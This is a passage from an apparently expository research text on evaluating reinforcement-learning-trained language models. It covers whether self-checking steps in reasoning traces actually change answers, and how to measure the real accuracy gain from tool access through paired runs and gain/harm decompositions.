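A curve can also jump when nothing in the model changes suddenly. Suppose a task takes ten steps, such as ten database queries, and the model fails if it gets any step wrong. If the steps are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the whole task succeeds with probability p¹⁰.

| Success rate per step | Average number of correct steps | Success rate for the whole task |
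| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 60% | 6 | 0.6% |
| 70% | 7 | 2.8% |
| 80% | 8 | 10.7% |
| 90% | 9 | 34.9% |

The model improves by the same amount from each row to the next. But a plot of the last column stays near zero for most of training and then rises sharply, with more than two-thirds of the increase between the last two rows. A small test exaggerates the effect, because 200 attempts at a true success rate of 0.1% will probably include no successes.

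Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo made this argument well known in 2023 with *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, which compared small and large models rather than training steps. Many of the reported jumps came from metrics that gave no credit for a nearly correct answer. When the researchers counted the wrong tokens in an arithmetic answer, or used larger tests, the improvement looked much smoother.

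Jason Wei, the lead author of the 2022 paper that popularized the term "emergent abilities", replied that exact success is often what people care about. A sum with one wrong digit is wrong, and a program that almost runs is of little use. In 2024, Du and colleagues found that on some tasks, performance stayed at chance until a model's pretraining loss fell below a threshold. This pattern remained with continuous metrics, so the choice of metric can't explain every jump.

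An agent becomes far more useful when it goes from completing 0.1% of tasks to 35%, but that increase doesn't show that it suddenly discovered a strategy. To look for such a discovery, researchers should plot the success rate of each part of the task separately, for example the share of queries that run, the share of errors the model repairs, and the share of results it uses correctly. If one of those rates also jumps within a few training steps, in several runs, something probably changed quickly in the model, though it may be an old behavior that became common.

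### What a curve should report

A good caption lets a reader tell which kinds of variation the plot includes. An invented example might read:

> The figure shows the share of rollouts in which the model runs a program after stating an answer. Thin lines show five training runs with different seeds, and the thick line shows their mean. None of the lines are smoothed. At each of 12 checkpoints, the model answered the same 200 questions 8 times each, at temperature 1 and with at most 4 tool calls per answer. Bars show 95% intervals from resampling questions within each run. One judge model labeled all traces together in random order.

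In the text, researchers should also report the detector's error rates at early and late checkpoints and explain how they chose any checkpoint they discuss in detail. If the length of the traces or the number of errors in them changed during training, researchers should plot those curves in the same figure, since either can change the rate of a behavior.

Many teams can't afford five runs. Each of Zheng and colleagues' tool-use runs used 256 processors for about 18 hours. A team with one run can still publish a useful curve if it describes the result as what happened in that run, not as a general effect of the training method. If the team can afford a second run, repeating the main configuration with a new seed will often be more informative than trying another variant. Without repeats, the team can't tell whether a difference between variants is larger than the difference between two runs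 that differ only in their seed.

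## Does a checking step change the answer?

Training can make a model check its work more often without making it better at finding mistakes. Some researchers suspect this happens a lot, at least with checks in plain text. On this view, the model has usually settled on an answer by the time it writes "wait", and the check only repeats or elaborates on that answer.

In an example from *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a model has to find the side length of the equal-sided octagon left after cutting the corners off a square with 10-inch sides. It gets 10√2 − 10, or 4.14 inches. Then it writes "Wait, but let me compute" the same expression "more accurately", uses more decimal places, and gets 4.14 again. When Zhao and colleagues altered these sentences, the probability of the model's answer hardly changed.

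There are good reasons to expect checks that don't change the answer. GRPO rewards idle steps in a successful rollout along with useful ones, and an outcome reward doesn't penalize the extra words. A check in plain text also adds no new information, so a model that misread the question rereads it with its own wrong answer in context. Running a program can add information because the output comes from outside the model.

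Comparing traces with and without a check is a poor test of whether checking changes the answer, because hard questions lead to more checks. The largest study of the subject shows how much this affects the comparison.

### A million traces

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, looked for "aha" moments throughout training. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with GRPO on three tasks: competition mathematics, cryptic crossword clues, and Rush Hour, a puzzle in which the player slides vehicles around a crowded grid to free one car. They saved 20 checkpoints per task and had each one answer every test question eight times at each of four temperatures. They also trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B on mathematics, with ten checkpoints each. Altogether they collected 1,043,200 traces, none of which involved tools.

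The researchers first looked for *shifts*, points where the model changes course. A script searched each trace for cues such as "wait", "actually", "instead" and "contradiction". If the script found one, GPT-4o decided whether the model had then made a real revision, such as dropping a candidate answer or switching methods. Traces without a cue and uncertain cases counted as having no shift.

An "aha" event had to meet three further conditions, which apply to one problem at one checkpoint:

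- at every earlier checkpoint, the model almost always failed the problem;
- at every earlier checkpoint, shifts on that problem were rare;
- at the current checkpoint, traces with a shift are right more often than the model's traces on that problem overall.

The definition therefore requires the behavior to be both new and helpful, at least on that problem. In mathematics, fewer than 0.6% of problem-checkpoint pairs met the conditions at any temperature, under the best thresholds found by a search.

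Ordinary shifts were more common, at 6.31% of traces. The table gives accuracy with and without a shift. The last column gives the difference in percentage points after a regression adjusts for which problem the model was answering.

| Model and task | Traces with a shift | Accuracy without a shift | Accuracy with a shift | Difference after adjustment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, crosswords | 1.2% | 9.6% | 20.1% | +3.3 (could be chance) |
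| Qwen2.5-1.5B, mathematics | 2.6% | 32.7% | 14.4% | −8.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Rush Hour | 14.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 1.5% | 66.1% | 28.2% | −8.3 |
| Llama 3.1-8B, mathematics | 5.0% | 45.7% | 28.2% | −5.3 |

Across all traces, accuracy was 6.6% with a shift and 29.0% without one. These totals are misleading because about 70% of the shifts came from Rush Hour puzzles, which the model almost never solved. Excluding those puzzles, shifts occurred in 2.8% of traces, and accuracy was about 22% with a shift and 40% without one.

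The raw gaps in mathematics are still large, but the adjustment removes more than half of each one. For Qwen2.5-7B, the gap shrinks from 38 points to 8. Most of the apparent harm therefore seems to come from the kind of problem on which models change course. The remaining gap doesn't show that shifts do damage, because a model may change course mainly when an attempt is already going wrong. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro call shifts "generally harmful", but a comparison of this kind can't establish that. Their claims that shifts are rare in these models and don't usually accompany success are better supported.

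The pattern didn't change as training went on. Shifts weren't reliably helpful when the model was uncertain either, which the researchers measured by *entropy*. Entropy is close to zero when the model gives nearly all the probability to one next token, and it rises as the probability spreads over more tokens. Among the 20% of mathematics traces with the highest average entropy, those with a shift were still 7.4 points less accurate than those without one.

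### How far the result reaches

The three models were small and gained only 4.0, 4.8 and 8.2 points on MATH-500, whereas DeepSeek-R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME rose about fivefold. Even if shifts are useless in a run that barely improves a model, they could still matter in one that improves it greatly. The mathematics prompt also capped responses at 750 tokens, which left little room to abandon one method and finish another.

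The researchers tested DeepSeek-R1 and found shifts in only two or three of 500 traces, which is surprisingly few for a model well known for writing "wait". One likely reason is that the detector processed only the first 4,096 characters of each trace, or roughly 1,000 tokens, and DeepSeek-R1 often writes much more than that.

The cue filter would also miss a change of method that no cue marks. The researchers read 100 responses without cues and found no such shifts. By the rule of three, the true rate in these responses could still be as high as 3%, above the 2.6% that the detector found in mathematics, so unmarked shifts could be as common as marked ones. GPT-4o's labels agreed well with the majority vote of human readers (a kappa of 0.79), but the comparison covered only 20 traces, and pairs of readers agreed with each other much less (0.42).

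Eight answers per problem are also too few for the "aha" definition. If shifts occur independently in 2.6% of traces, about four out of five batches of eight contain none, so the third condition can't be tested in them. When an event does qualify, it may be by chance. In each of the five mathematics examples the researchers print, only one of the eight traces had a shift, and only that trace reached the right answer. If shifts and correct answers were unrelated, they would fall on the same trace one time in eight.

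Two of those five answers are in fact wrong. One gives −1/27 for a sum of absolute values, which can't be negative, and the other gives −1/8 where the correct value is 1/8. A few grading errors would hardly affect an average over 320,000 traces, but a single error is enough to create an "aha" event.

The crossword result has a different problem, because the prompt taught the model at least one of its shifts. In one printed example, the model rejects its first idea for the clue "Shoe liner at home on fish" and then finds INSOLE. The system prompt contains the same clue as a worked example, including the failed attempt and the correction, and the model repeats it almost word for word. Crosswords were the only task in which traces with a shift were more accurate, and there were only 130 test clues, so a few clues like this one could account for some of the advantage.

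### Asking the model to reconsider

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro also ran an experiment that avoids the problem of hard questions. They took the model's first answer, then queried it again with the same settings and an added line: "Wait, something is not right, we need to reconsider." Because they did this for every question, difficult ones didn't receive more reconsideration than easy ones.

On MATH-500, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-1.5B rose by 8.41 points, from 32.2% to 40.6%. The paper's introduction links this gain to high uncertainty, but the figure covers all the answers. In a larger set of traces, accuracy rose by 15.4 points for the most uncertain fifth and by 5.8 points for the rest.

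That difference may exist because the uncertain answers included more mistakes to fix, not because uncertainty makes a second look more effective. Only 19.7% of the uncertain answers were right the first time, compared with 35.9% of the others. When the researchers accounted for whether the first answer was right, uncertainty made almost no difference to the second. A smaller experiment with the final checkpoint did find a strong link, so the evidence is mixed.

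The average gain doesn't show how many answers changed from wrong to right and how many changed from right to wrong, and there were many of both. The table, calculated from the published counts, shows what happened to right and wrong first answers in mathematics.

| Model | First answers right | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers overturned | Net change in accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
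| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 32% | 23% | 23% | +8.4 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 55% | 34% | 17% | +6.0 points |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 44% | 22% | 37% | −4.2 points |

The smallest model was as likely to spoil a right answer as to repair a wrong one. It gained only because it had about twice as many wrong answers to begin with. In general,

net change = share wrong × correction rate − share right × overturning rate,

so reconsidering pays only if accuracy is below correction rate / (correction rate + overturning rate). For Qwen2.5-1.5B this limit is about 51%, and for Llama it is about 37%, which is lower than the accuracy it already had. If a model improves while these two rates stay the same, reconsidering can turn from a help into a hindrance.

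The best evidence here that reconsidering can repair errors comes from Qwen2.5-7B, which corrected wrong answers at twice the rate it overturned right ones. However, all three cues told the model to reconsider or start again, so the experiment has no neutral comparison. If a first attempt ran into the 750-token limit, a second might succeed just because it was shorter or had more room. Adding a neutral line such as "Let's continue" for half of the questions would show how much of the gain comes from suggesting that something is wrong.

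### The "Oops moment"

Qwen Pilot (2026), a team at Alibaba, uses the term "Oops moment" for the harmful case, in which the model reaches the correct result and then reasons its way to a wrong one. The team noticed this while training the base model Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, and describes it as prevalent. In one example, the model writes "Wait, let me double check", invents a requirement about "non-isomorphic cycle graphs", and ends with the wrong answer.

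Liu and colleagues had already found the same habit in base models, so reinforcement learning may not have created it. Training should discourage the habit, because a model earns no reward when it replaces a correct answer with a wrong one. However, GRPO also penalizes the correct solution that came before the mistake.

A detector that detects only reflection would count an "aha" and an "oops" as the same behavior. To tell them apart, researchers need to know what the model would have answered before it reflected.

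### Editing a trace

Researchers can test whether a checking step changes the answer by altering the text of the trace and recording whether the answer changes. Suppose the model in the invented trace from earlier had no interpreter, reached the same wrong total of 2,733, and then wrote, "Wait, I counted the multiples of 15 twice. They add up to 315, so the sum is 2,418."

**Truncation** is the easiest test to run. The researcher cuts the trace just before "Wait", adds a phrase such as "The final answer is", and records what the model writes next, then repeats this with a cut just after the check. If the answer changes from 2,733 to 2,418, the check made a difference. If the model already gives 2,418 at the first cut, it had corrected the total without the written check. However, a forced answer may differ from the one the model would have given with more room to write, so cutting too early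 can make a step look useless.

In a **deletion** test, the researcher removes the check and any later text that depends on it, but keeps the rest of the trace. If the trace still ends with "2,418, as found above", the model can copy the number, and the check will seem unnecessary.

In a **corruption** test, the researcher changes a detail of the check, for example by replacing 315 with 318 and removing the total that follows. An answer of 2,415 would mean that the model used the altered figure. An answer of 2,418 could mean either that the model ignored the check or that it noticed 318 was wrong.

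Inserting an error is the most direct test of whether checking catches mistakes. The researcher changes a number in a correct solution and lets the model continue from there. Kou and colleagues used this method to measure how often "wait" followed an arithmetic error. To measure whether the model fixes the error as well as flags it, a researcher would also record how often the final answer was right. Running the same number of continuations from the unaltered solution would show how often the model "corrects" something that was already right.

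Finally, the researcher can **resample** by returning to the point just before "Wait" and having the model write, say, 100 new continuations. If 90 of them reach 2,418, including many without "wait", this check wasn't needed. Comparing continuations that happen to contain a check with those that don't has the same problem as before, because the model determined which ones contain a check. A fairer comparison starts half of the continuations with "Wait, let me check" and the other half with "So the answer is".

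In a trace with tools, researchers can also replace the tool's result.

### A score for each step

Deletion and corruption both understate a step's importance when a trace contains two good routes to the answer. If a model solves a problem by algebra and confirms the result by geometry, removing either one doesn't change the answer, because the other is still there. Each route looks useless, although removing both might leave the model with no answer.

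Zhao and colleagues designed their *True-Thinking Score* to deal with this. They treat each sentence as a step and corrupt it by adding or subtracting 1, 2 or 3 from its numbers, or delete it if it has none. After the step, they add "The final result is" and measure the probability of the answer that the model gave at the end of its full, unaltered trace. They do this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in the earlier steps corrupted. The score is the average size of the two effects:

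score = ½ × (size of the step's effect with earlier steps intact + size of its effect with earlier steps corrupted).

Suppose corrupting a check lowers the probability of the answer from 98% to 97% when the earlier steps are intact, and from 60% to 5% when they are corrupted too. The effects are 0.01 and 0.55, so the score is their average, 0.28. A test that corrupted only the check would have measured an effect of 0.01, and the check would have seemed unimportant.

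Zhao and colleagues applied the score to eleven open models with between 1.5 billion and a trillion parameters. They found steps with strong influence scattered among many with very little, which they call decorative. Only 2.3% of steps scored above 0.7 when a Qwen2.5-7B model fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's outputs answered AIME questions.

The 2.3% figure understates how much the reasoning matters. A step can reach 0.7 only if its two effects add up to at least 1.4, so it must have a large effect in both tests. A check that fully secures the answer when the earlier steps are wrong, but isn't needed when they are right, scores at most 0.5 and so is never counted in the 2.3%. The researchers call a self-check decorative only if each of its steps scores below 0.005, as the octagon check's steps did.

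They also show that models can ignore a check that would have helped. They corrupted the numbers before a correct self-check and asked for the answer. In one of their two examples, the model followed the check and answered correctly. In the other, it ignored the check and gave a wrong answer based on the corrupted numbers. They could recover about half of the cases like the second by altering the model's internal activations. Such failures are better evidence against those checks than a low score alone, because there was an error to catch and the text needed to catch it was already there.

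The score measures how much a step influences the model's final answer, whether or not that answer is right. A step that leads the model into a mistake can score as highly as one that corrects a mistake. A high score for a self-check therefore doesn't show that checking improved accuracy, and a model could raise its average score by taking more steps that lead it into mistakes.

As a practical test, Zhao and colleagues removed low-scoring steps from traces and trained models on the shortened versions. They report a 66% cut in reasoning length with no loss of performance, but their results table shows a fall from 732 to 488 tokens, which is a cut of a third. Even this smaller cut supports the view that many steps were dispensable, at least after the model had learned to work without them.

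### What an edit can get wrong

An edited trace may be unlike anything the model would write. In one example, the model simplifies a trigonometric expression to cot x and then checks the result. Zhao and colleagues changed the numbers in the check by small amounts, which made it nonsense by replacing squares with sin⁵ x and cos⁴ x. The probability of cot x changed by less than one part in 100 billion. They list the check as decorative, but a careful reader would also keep cot x after seeing a garbled line. Replacing the check with a plausible argument for a different answer would be a harder and probably fairer test.

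Easy questions cause a similar problem. If a model can answer a question without writing anything down, no step in its trace will have much effect on the answer. A check's small effect may then reflect how easy the question is as much as the check itself. Researchers can identify these questions by asking the model to answer without any reasoning, then report their results separately.

Asking for an answer immediately after each step also misses delayed effects. Checks often begin with a sentence like "Let me check this another way", which contains no result, so deleting it and asking for an answer right away will rarely change anything. Such a sentence mainly affects what the model writes next. It might lead the model to find a mistake it would otherwise have missed, which only a test that lets the model continue can detect.

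Resampling avoids most of these difficulties because the model writes all of the text itself. It takes much more compute, since testing one step requires dozens of complete continuations, and researchers have to repeat the test over many traces.

### Checking answers about pictures

Researchers can also test checking in models that reason about images, because they can remove the image that the model is supposed to check against. In *Aha Moment Revisited*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) studied five such models that other teams had trained with reinforcement learning. In one experiment, each model wrote four or eight answers to a question and then chose the one it judged best. The researchers compared this with a majority vote, which takes the most common answer without checking.

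Voting beat asking the model to choose an answer in 19 of 20 comparisons across two sets of questions, sometimes by a wide margin. With four answers to each geometry question, VLAA-Thinker-3B scored 46.4% by voting and 27.5% by choosing. Wu and colleagues explain that this model tended to solve the question again instead of picking a response, so part of the gap reflects a failure to follow instructions.

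Wu and colleagues then hid the image while the model chose. This improved the result in ten of the 20 comparisons, worsened it in nine and left one unchanged. They emphasize the cases where the models did better without the image, but the full results suggest that the image made no consistent difference. That is nearly as damaging, because a model that judges answers about a diagram equally well without seeing it is probably judging how convincing the text sounds.

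Because choosing between finished answers differs from catching a mistake halfway through, Wu and colleagues also had a judge model mark responses that contained verification or backtracking. They conclude that these "aha moments" don't lead to higher accuracy, but their results on geometry questions are mixed. For three of the five models, the marked answers were about three to five points more accurate than all of the model's answers under the same selection method. For the other two, the marked answers were 0.2 and 2.9 points less accurate. The researchers reported only the selection method that gave the marked answers their highest accuracy, which favors those answers. The comparison also doesn't hold the question fixed, so it can't show whether the checks helped. Finally, the researchers prompted the judge to look for "beneficial" behaviors, which invites the bias described earlier.

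### Rare repairs

Checking may be worthwhile even if most checks don't change the answer, since most answers may already be right. To judge its value, researchers have to look at the cases where the answer was wrong before the check.

Suppose a model is right 95% of the time before it checks its answers, and checking corrects 40% of its wrong answers but spoils 0.5% of its right ones. The corrections raise accuracy by 2.0 points and the spoiled answers lower it by about 0.5, for a net gain of about 1.5. The check changes the answer in only about 2.5% of traces, so a researcher who removed it from 50 traces would have a 28% chance of seeing no change at all, and might well conclude that the check has no effect.

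A gain of 1.5 points justifies the extra tokens on some tasks but not others. If a task takes 20 steps in a row and each one has to be right, raising accuracy from 95% to 96.5% per step raises the chance of finishing correctly from 36% to 49%. For a single question, the results for image models suggest that accuracy might improve more if the model used the same tokens to write a second and third answer and took a vote.

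Sampling ordinary traces is a poor way to test whether checking repairs errors, because most of the traces contain no errors. It is more useful to measure how often checking corrects wrong answers and how often it overturns right ones. There is some evidence that checking does repair errors. The OLMo-3 model that Kou and colleagues tested wrote "wait" much more often after an inserted mistake, although that doesn't show how often it then fixed the mistake. Nyandwi and colleagues found that self-correction was associated with higher accuracy on the same problem, although their judge knew the right answer.

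Both findings are compatible with the octagon example. A model may repeat its checks without effect when its work is sound and still react when something is wrong. To measure how often it does each, a researcher would have the same checkpoint continue from matched traces with and without an error, and tally the final answers. Running the same test on the starting model would show whether reinforcement learning made the model better at repairing errors or only made it check more often.

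## Does access to the tool raise accuracy?

To test whether a tool raises accuracy, researchers run the same checkpoint on the same questions with and without the tool, then compare the scores. Repeating this throughout training can show whether the tool became more useful to the model. This is easier than testing whether a check written in plain text mattered, because that requires editing the trace.

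### The paired test

Hu and colleagues ran this test on their models. With tools on, a model could make from zero to eight calls. To turn tools off, they removed the tool descriptions from the prompt, so the model had to answer directly. The *gap* is accuracy with tools on minus accuracy with tools off.

Accuracy with a tool available can rise just because the model gets better at solving problems unaided. If it rises from 53% to 68% while accuracy without the tool rises from 50% to 65%, the tool adds 3 points both before and after. Xu and Wang interpret the joint rise in calculator calls and accuracy on Countdown as a sign that the model calls the tool when it helps. Running each checkpoint without the calculator would help show how much of the gain in accuracy came from better unaided problem-solving.

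The gap also depends on how researchers remove the tool. Removing it changes the prompt, and *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* reports that tool-calling scores can be highly sensitive to the system prompt and the conversation template. A model trained with a tool may also have had little recent training in answering without one, which would exaggerate the tool's value.

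### Gains and harms

A small difference between accuracy with and without the tool can hide large gains and losses that cancel out. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) developed a method to separate these effects, MED (Measure–Explain–Diagnose), in *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* They sort the questions into those the model fails without tools (F) and those it solves without tools (S), then examine how the model does on each group when the tool is available.

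The gap is the share of questions the model gains with the tool minus the share it loses, so it has the same form as the earlier formula for reconsidering an answer:

gap = P(F) × P(right | F) − P(S) × P(wrong | S).

Here P(right | F) is the share of F that the model gets right with the tool available, and P(wrong | S) is the share of S that it gets wrong. Splitting each part by whether the model called the tool gives four terms:

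gap = P(F) × P(call | F) × P(right | call, F)
+ P(F) × P(no call | F) × P(right | no call, F)
− P(S) × P(call | S) × P(wrong | call, S)
− P(S) × P(no call | S) × P(wrong | no call, S).

Ma and colleagues name the terms call gain, schema gain, call harm and schema harm. The *schema* is the description of the tool in the prompt, which can affect an answer even if the model never calls the tool.

In an invented example, a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly without tools. When given a tool, it calls it on 20 of the 40 questions it had failed and gets 6 of those right. It gets 1 of the other 20 right without calling the tool. It also calls the tool on 30 of the 60 questions it had solved and gets 3 of those wrong. It gets 1 of the other 30 wrong without a call.

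| Term | Size of group | Share called or not called | Share whose result changed | Effect on accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Call gain | 40% | 20 of 40 | 6 of 20 | +6 points |
| Schema gain | 40% | 20 of 40 | 1 of 20 | +1 point |
| Call harm | 60% | 30 of 60 | 3 of 30 | −3 points |
| Schema harm | 60% | 30 of 60 | 1 of 30 | −1 point |
| Gap | | | | +3 points |

In the example, the model called the tool on half of the questions, but its accuracy rose by only 3 points. If it had called the tool on all 40 failures and none of the successes, with the same rates of change, it would have fixed 12 answers and lost 2, for a gap of +10 points.

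Ma and colleagues call the three factors in each term *mass* (the size of the group), *policy* (how often the model calls the tool) and *quality* (what happens after that). A term can shrink even if the model uses the tool as well as before. For example, if the model got better at solving problems without the tool, its failures might drop from 40 to 20. If it still called the tool on half of them and fixed 30% of those, call gain would fall from 6 points to 3. A shrinking gap may therefore mean that the model needs the tool less.

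Hu and colleagues also report accuracy on only the rollouts where the model called a tool. This figure is hard to interpret without the paired runs. In the example, the model correctly answers 33 of the 50 questions on which it calls the tool, or 66%. If it called the tool only on the 40 failures, this figure would fall to 30%, even though the tool would be helping more.

### The crop-and-zoom experiment

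Ma and colleagues applied MED to two models that answer questions about images. The models could get an enlarged crop of an image by giving the coordinates of a rectangle. Qwen3-VL-8B was trained to use this tool before its release, but Qwen2.5-VL-7B was not explicitly trained on it. The researchers trained both models on about 15,000 questions with GRPO and an outcome reward. They tested each model on six benchmarks at 21 checkpoints, including the starting model.

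| | Qwen2.5-VL, start | Qwen2.5-VL, end | Qwen3-VL, start | Qwen3-VL, end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy without the tool | 48.4% | 63.4% | 53.0% | 69.3% |
| Accuracy with the tool | 41.9% | 65.4% | 61.2% | 74.2% |
| Gap, in points | −6.4 | +2.0 | +8.2 | +4.9 |
| Tool-free failures fixed after a call | 9.7% | 13.2% | 41.1% | 36.6% |
| Tool-free successes broken after a call | 39.8% | 4.4% | 15.7% | 6.8% |

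Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy rose by 23.4 points with the tool, but it also rose by 15.0 points without it, so most of the gain is not strong evidence that the model learned to use the tool. The other 8.4 points came from a change in the gap between accuracy with the tool and accuracy without it, and 6.4 of those only made up for the tool lowering accuracy at the start. Qwen3-VL improved more without the tool (16.3 points) than with it (13.0), so its gap shrank.

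Ma and colleagues calculate the tool's share of the total change over the whole run. They add up the size of the change in the gap at every checkpoint, do the same for tool-free accuracy, and divide the first sum by the total of both. The share is 0.30 for Qwen2.5-VL (95% interval 0.20 to 0.41) and 0.22 for Qwen3-VL (0.10 to 0.31), and they conclude that over 70% of the learning progress is intrinsic to the model. The intervals are wide, and the calculation ignores the direction of each change. For Qwen3-VL, the 0.22 mostly measures a decline in the tool's advantage, so it doesn't mean that the tool produced 22% of the improvement.

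The last two rows of the table support the paper's main finding, that training mostly made the tool less harmful. The share of successes broken after a call fell sharply in both models, well beyond the 95% intervals. The share of failures fixed after a call barely changed, and its intervals at the start and end of training overlap for both models.

A flat repair rate could hide progress, because the questions a model still fails late in training tend to be harder than the ones it failed at first. Ma and colleagues therefore also tracked the questions each model had failed at the start. Success after a tool call rose substantially on those questions, but by then the model could solve many of them without the tool. There was little improvement on the ones it still couldn't solve without it.

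The researchers also read Qwen2.5-VL's remaining errors on three of the benchmarks. Of 370 questions that the model failed at both the start and the end of training, with and without the tool, it made no tool call on 271. In a sample of 100 of these, the researchers judged that it should have called the tool on 82. On the other 99 questions, it cropped the wrong area 52 times and misread a crop that contained the answer 37 times. The remaining 10 crops were in the right place but still too hard to read. The model could therefore have used the tool much better, but training with the outcome reward had not taught it to.

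### Training without the tool, and a bonus for using it

Practice with the tool apparently contributed almost nothing to the improvement in tool-free accuracy. Seeing many enlarged crops might, for example, have taught a model where to look in the full picture. To test for such effects, Ma and colleagues repeated the training with no tool access. Without the tool, Qwen2.5-VL then reached 64.4%, compared with 63.6% after training with it, and Qwen3-VL reached 67.8%, compared with 68.1%.

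These runs also give a fairer estimate of the tool's value, because they compare a model trained and tested with the tool to one trained and tested without it. Here the tool added about 1 point of accuracy for Qwen2.5-VL and about 6 for Qwen3-VL. These estimates are rough because each comes from a single pair of training runs. Ma and colleagues also report slightly different figures for the same quantity in different places, such as 68.1% and 69.3% for Qwen3-VL's final tool-free accuracy.

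The Qwen2.5-VL model trained without the tool almost never called it when the researchers made it available, so call harm was close to zero. A fall in call harm is evidence of better tool use only if the model keeps calling the tool, as Qwen2.5-VL did after training with it.

In another variant, a response earned an extra 0.1 reward if it was correct and had called the tool. Qwen2.5-VL then called the tool far more often, both on questions it could solve without it and on questions it could not. Call gain and call harm both rose, while the repair rate improved only modestly. Plotting only the number of calls, or only the questions the tool fixed, would have made the bonus look like a clear success. The bonus made little difference to Qwen3-VL, which could already use the tool.

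Cui, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-to-Self*, repeated this kind of comparison with four training runs per condition, starting from a model fine-tuned on tool-use examples. The model trained with tools learned faster and reached a higher peak score than the one trained without them (0.76 compared with 0.72), but it then declined while the other kept improving. The gap between them peaked at 6.4 points at step 125, then fell to 3.6, so the measured benefit of tools depended on when training stopped.

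### Correct answers per call

Running every checkpoint twice takes a lot of compute, so some researchers use measures that need only the tool-available runs. Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *OTC*, define *tool productivity* as the number of correct answers divided by the total number of tool calls. To train models to raise it, they track the fewest calls that have led to a correct answer on each question, and give a correct response full reward only if it uses that many calls. Wrong answers get no reward, so the model gains nothing by skipping a call it needs.

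Productivity, the number of correct answers per tool call, can rise while accuracy falls. On AIME 2024, the ToRL method scored 26.7% with an average of 2.0 calls per question, or 13.4 correct answers per 100 calls. OTC scored 20.0% with 0.6 calls, or 33.3 correct answers per 100 calls. These results are preliminary and come from only 30 questions. On a much larger set of factual questions, OTC made 70% fewer searches than Search-R1, a model trained to use a search engine, with nearly the same accuracy (44.4% compared with 44.9%).

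The numerator includes answers the model would have got right anyway. In the invented example, 63 correct answers from 50 calls give 1.26 per call. A model that solved the same 60 questions by itself and made one pointless call would score 60 per call, although its gap would be zero. The measure is undefined when there are no calls, and Wang and colleagues leave it blank for models without tools. Productivity is a reasonable measure of cost, because skipping the tool on easy questions saves money, but it doesn't measure how much the tool helps. Dividing the gap by the number of calls per question would come closer to measuring that, and in the example it gives 0.06 extra correct answers per call.

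Productivity also depends on the limit on calls. *AdaTIR* (2026) compared its method with ToRL and OTC under a limit of one call. That method's productivity on AIME 2024 was 2.2 times ToRL's and 3.6 times OTC's, which implies that ToRL scored higher than OTC. Wang and colleagues, who allowed three calls, found the reverse. A limit of one would reduce ToRL's calls the most, so it could raise ToRL's score without making the tool more useful.

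### The tool-use tax

In *Are Tools All We Need?*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) divide the gap differently, by how much each part of the tool-use procedure raises or lowers accuracy. They call the loss from the procedure itself the *tool-use tax*. They tested three existing models, rather than checkpoints from a training run, on two question sets with distracting text added. The models had a calculator for GSM8K, and for HotpotQA, a set of factual questions, they also had tools to search and read the text provided.

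Each model answered under four conditions: plain-text reasoning, a prompt in the style of a tool-using system but with no tools, tools that returned a useless placeholder, and working tools. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from each condition to the next.

| Questions and model | Tool-style prompt | Calls with placeholder results | Real results | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
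| GSM8K, Qwen3-4B | −0.6 | −54.2 | +21.4 | −33.4 |
| GSM8K, Qwen3-32B | −12.8 | −27.6 | +24.8 | −15.6 |
| GSM8K, GPT-4.1-mini | −4.0 | −37.9 | +27.8 | −14.1 |
| HotpotQA, Qwen3-4B | −3.9 | −14.2 | +15.6 | −2.5 |
| HotpotQA, Qwen3-32B | −0.2 | −1.9 | +1.0 | −1.1 |
| HotpotQA, GPT-4.1-mini | −1.4 | −0.8 | +1.6 | −0.6 |

Every model did worse with tools than without them. Distraction can't be the main reason for the drop on GSM8K, because the gaps were larger on the base version of the questions. The models also had trouble using correct tool results. When Zhang and colleagues made the calculator return the correct final answer, GPT-4.1-mini scored 82.2%, still below the 90.7% it had reached by reasoning alone.

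The two large columns are harder to interpret than the total, because a model that sends its arithmetic to a calculator and gets back only a placeholder may fail a problem it could easily have solved by itself. That failure counts as a loss from the procedure, and when the real calculator prevents it, the same question also counts as a gain from the tool. Both figures may therefore be too large, although their errors cancel in the total.

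Zhang and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B solved 673 GSM8K questions with a working calculator that it had failed with a placeholder, but it could solve 603 of them (89.6%) by plain reasoning. They call this *capability overlap* and conclude that many gains from tools are redundant. *With Tools or Because of Tools?* (2026) similarly finds little evidence that tools consistently enlarge the set of problems that two trained image agents can solve.

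Ma and colleagues found a related problem when they showed their models the tool description before training but forbade them to use the tool. Qwen3-VL's accuracy fell from 53.0% to 40.0%. Compared with 40.0%, the working tool would have appeared to add 21 points instead of 8, so they kept the ordinary tool-free prompt as their baseline. Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy fell from 48.4% to 42.6%, about the same as its score with a working tool. Most of its initial loss in accuracy therefore occurred even with no successful crops. After training, the tool slightly raised its accuracy, so a model can learn to avoid at least some of this loss.

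### When two runs of the same model disagree

A model that answers the same questions twice without tools will solve some only the first time and others only the second. A paired test would count differences like these as gains and harms even if the tool had no effect.

Suppose that, without tools, the model always solves 50 of the 100 questions in the invented example, never solves 30, and solves each of the other 20 half the time. It averages 60 correct answers. If it takes the test twice, it will on average solve 5 questions in the second run that it failed in the first, and fail 5 that it had solved. For a question with success rate p, the chance of a change in each direction is p × (1 − p), so the noise is greatest for questions the model solves about half the time.

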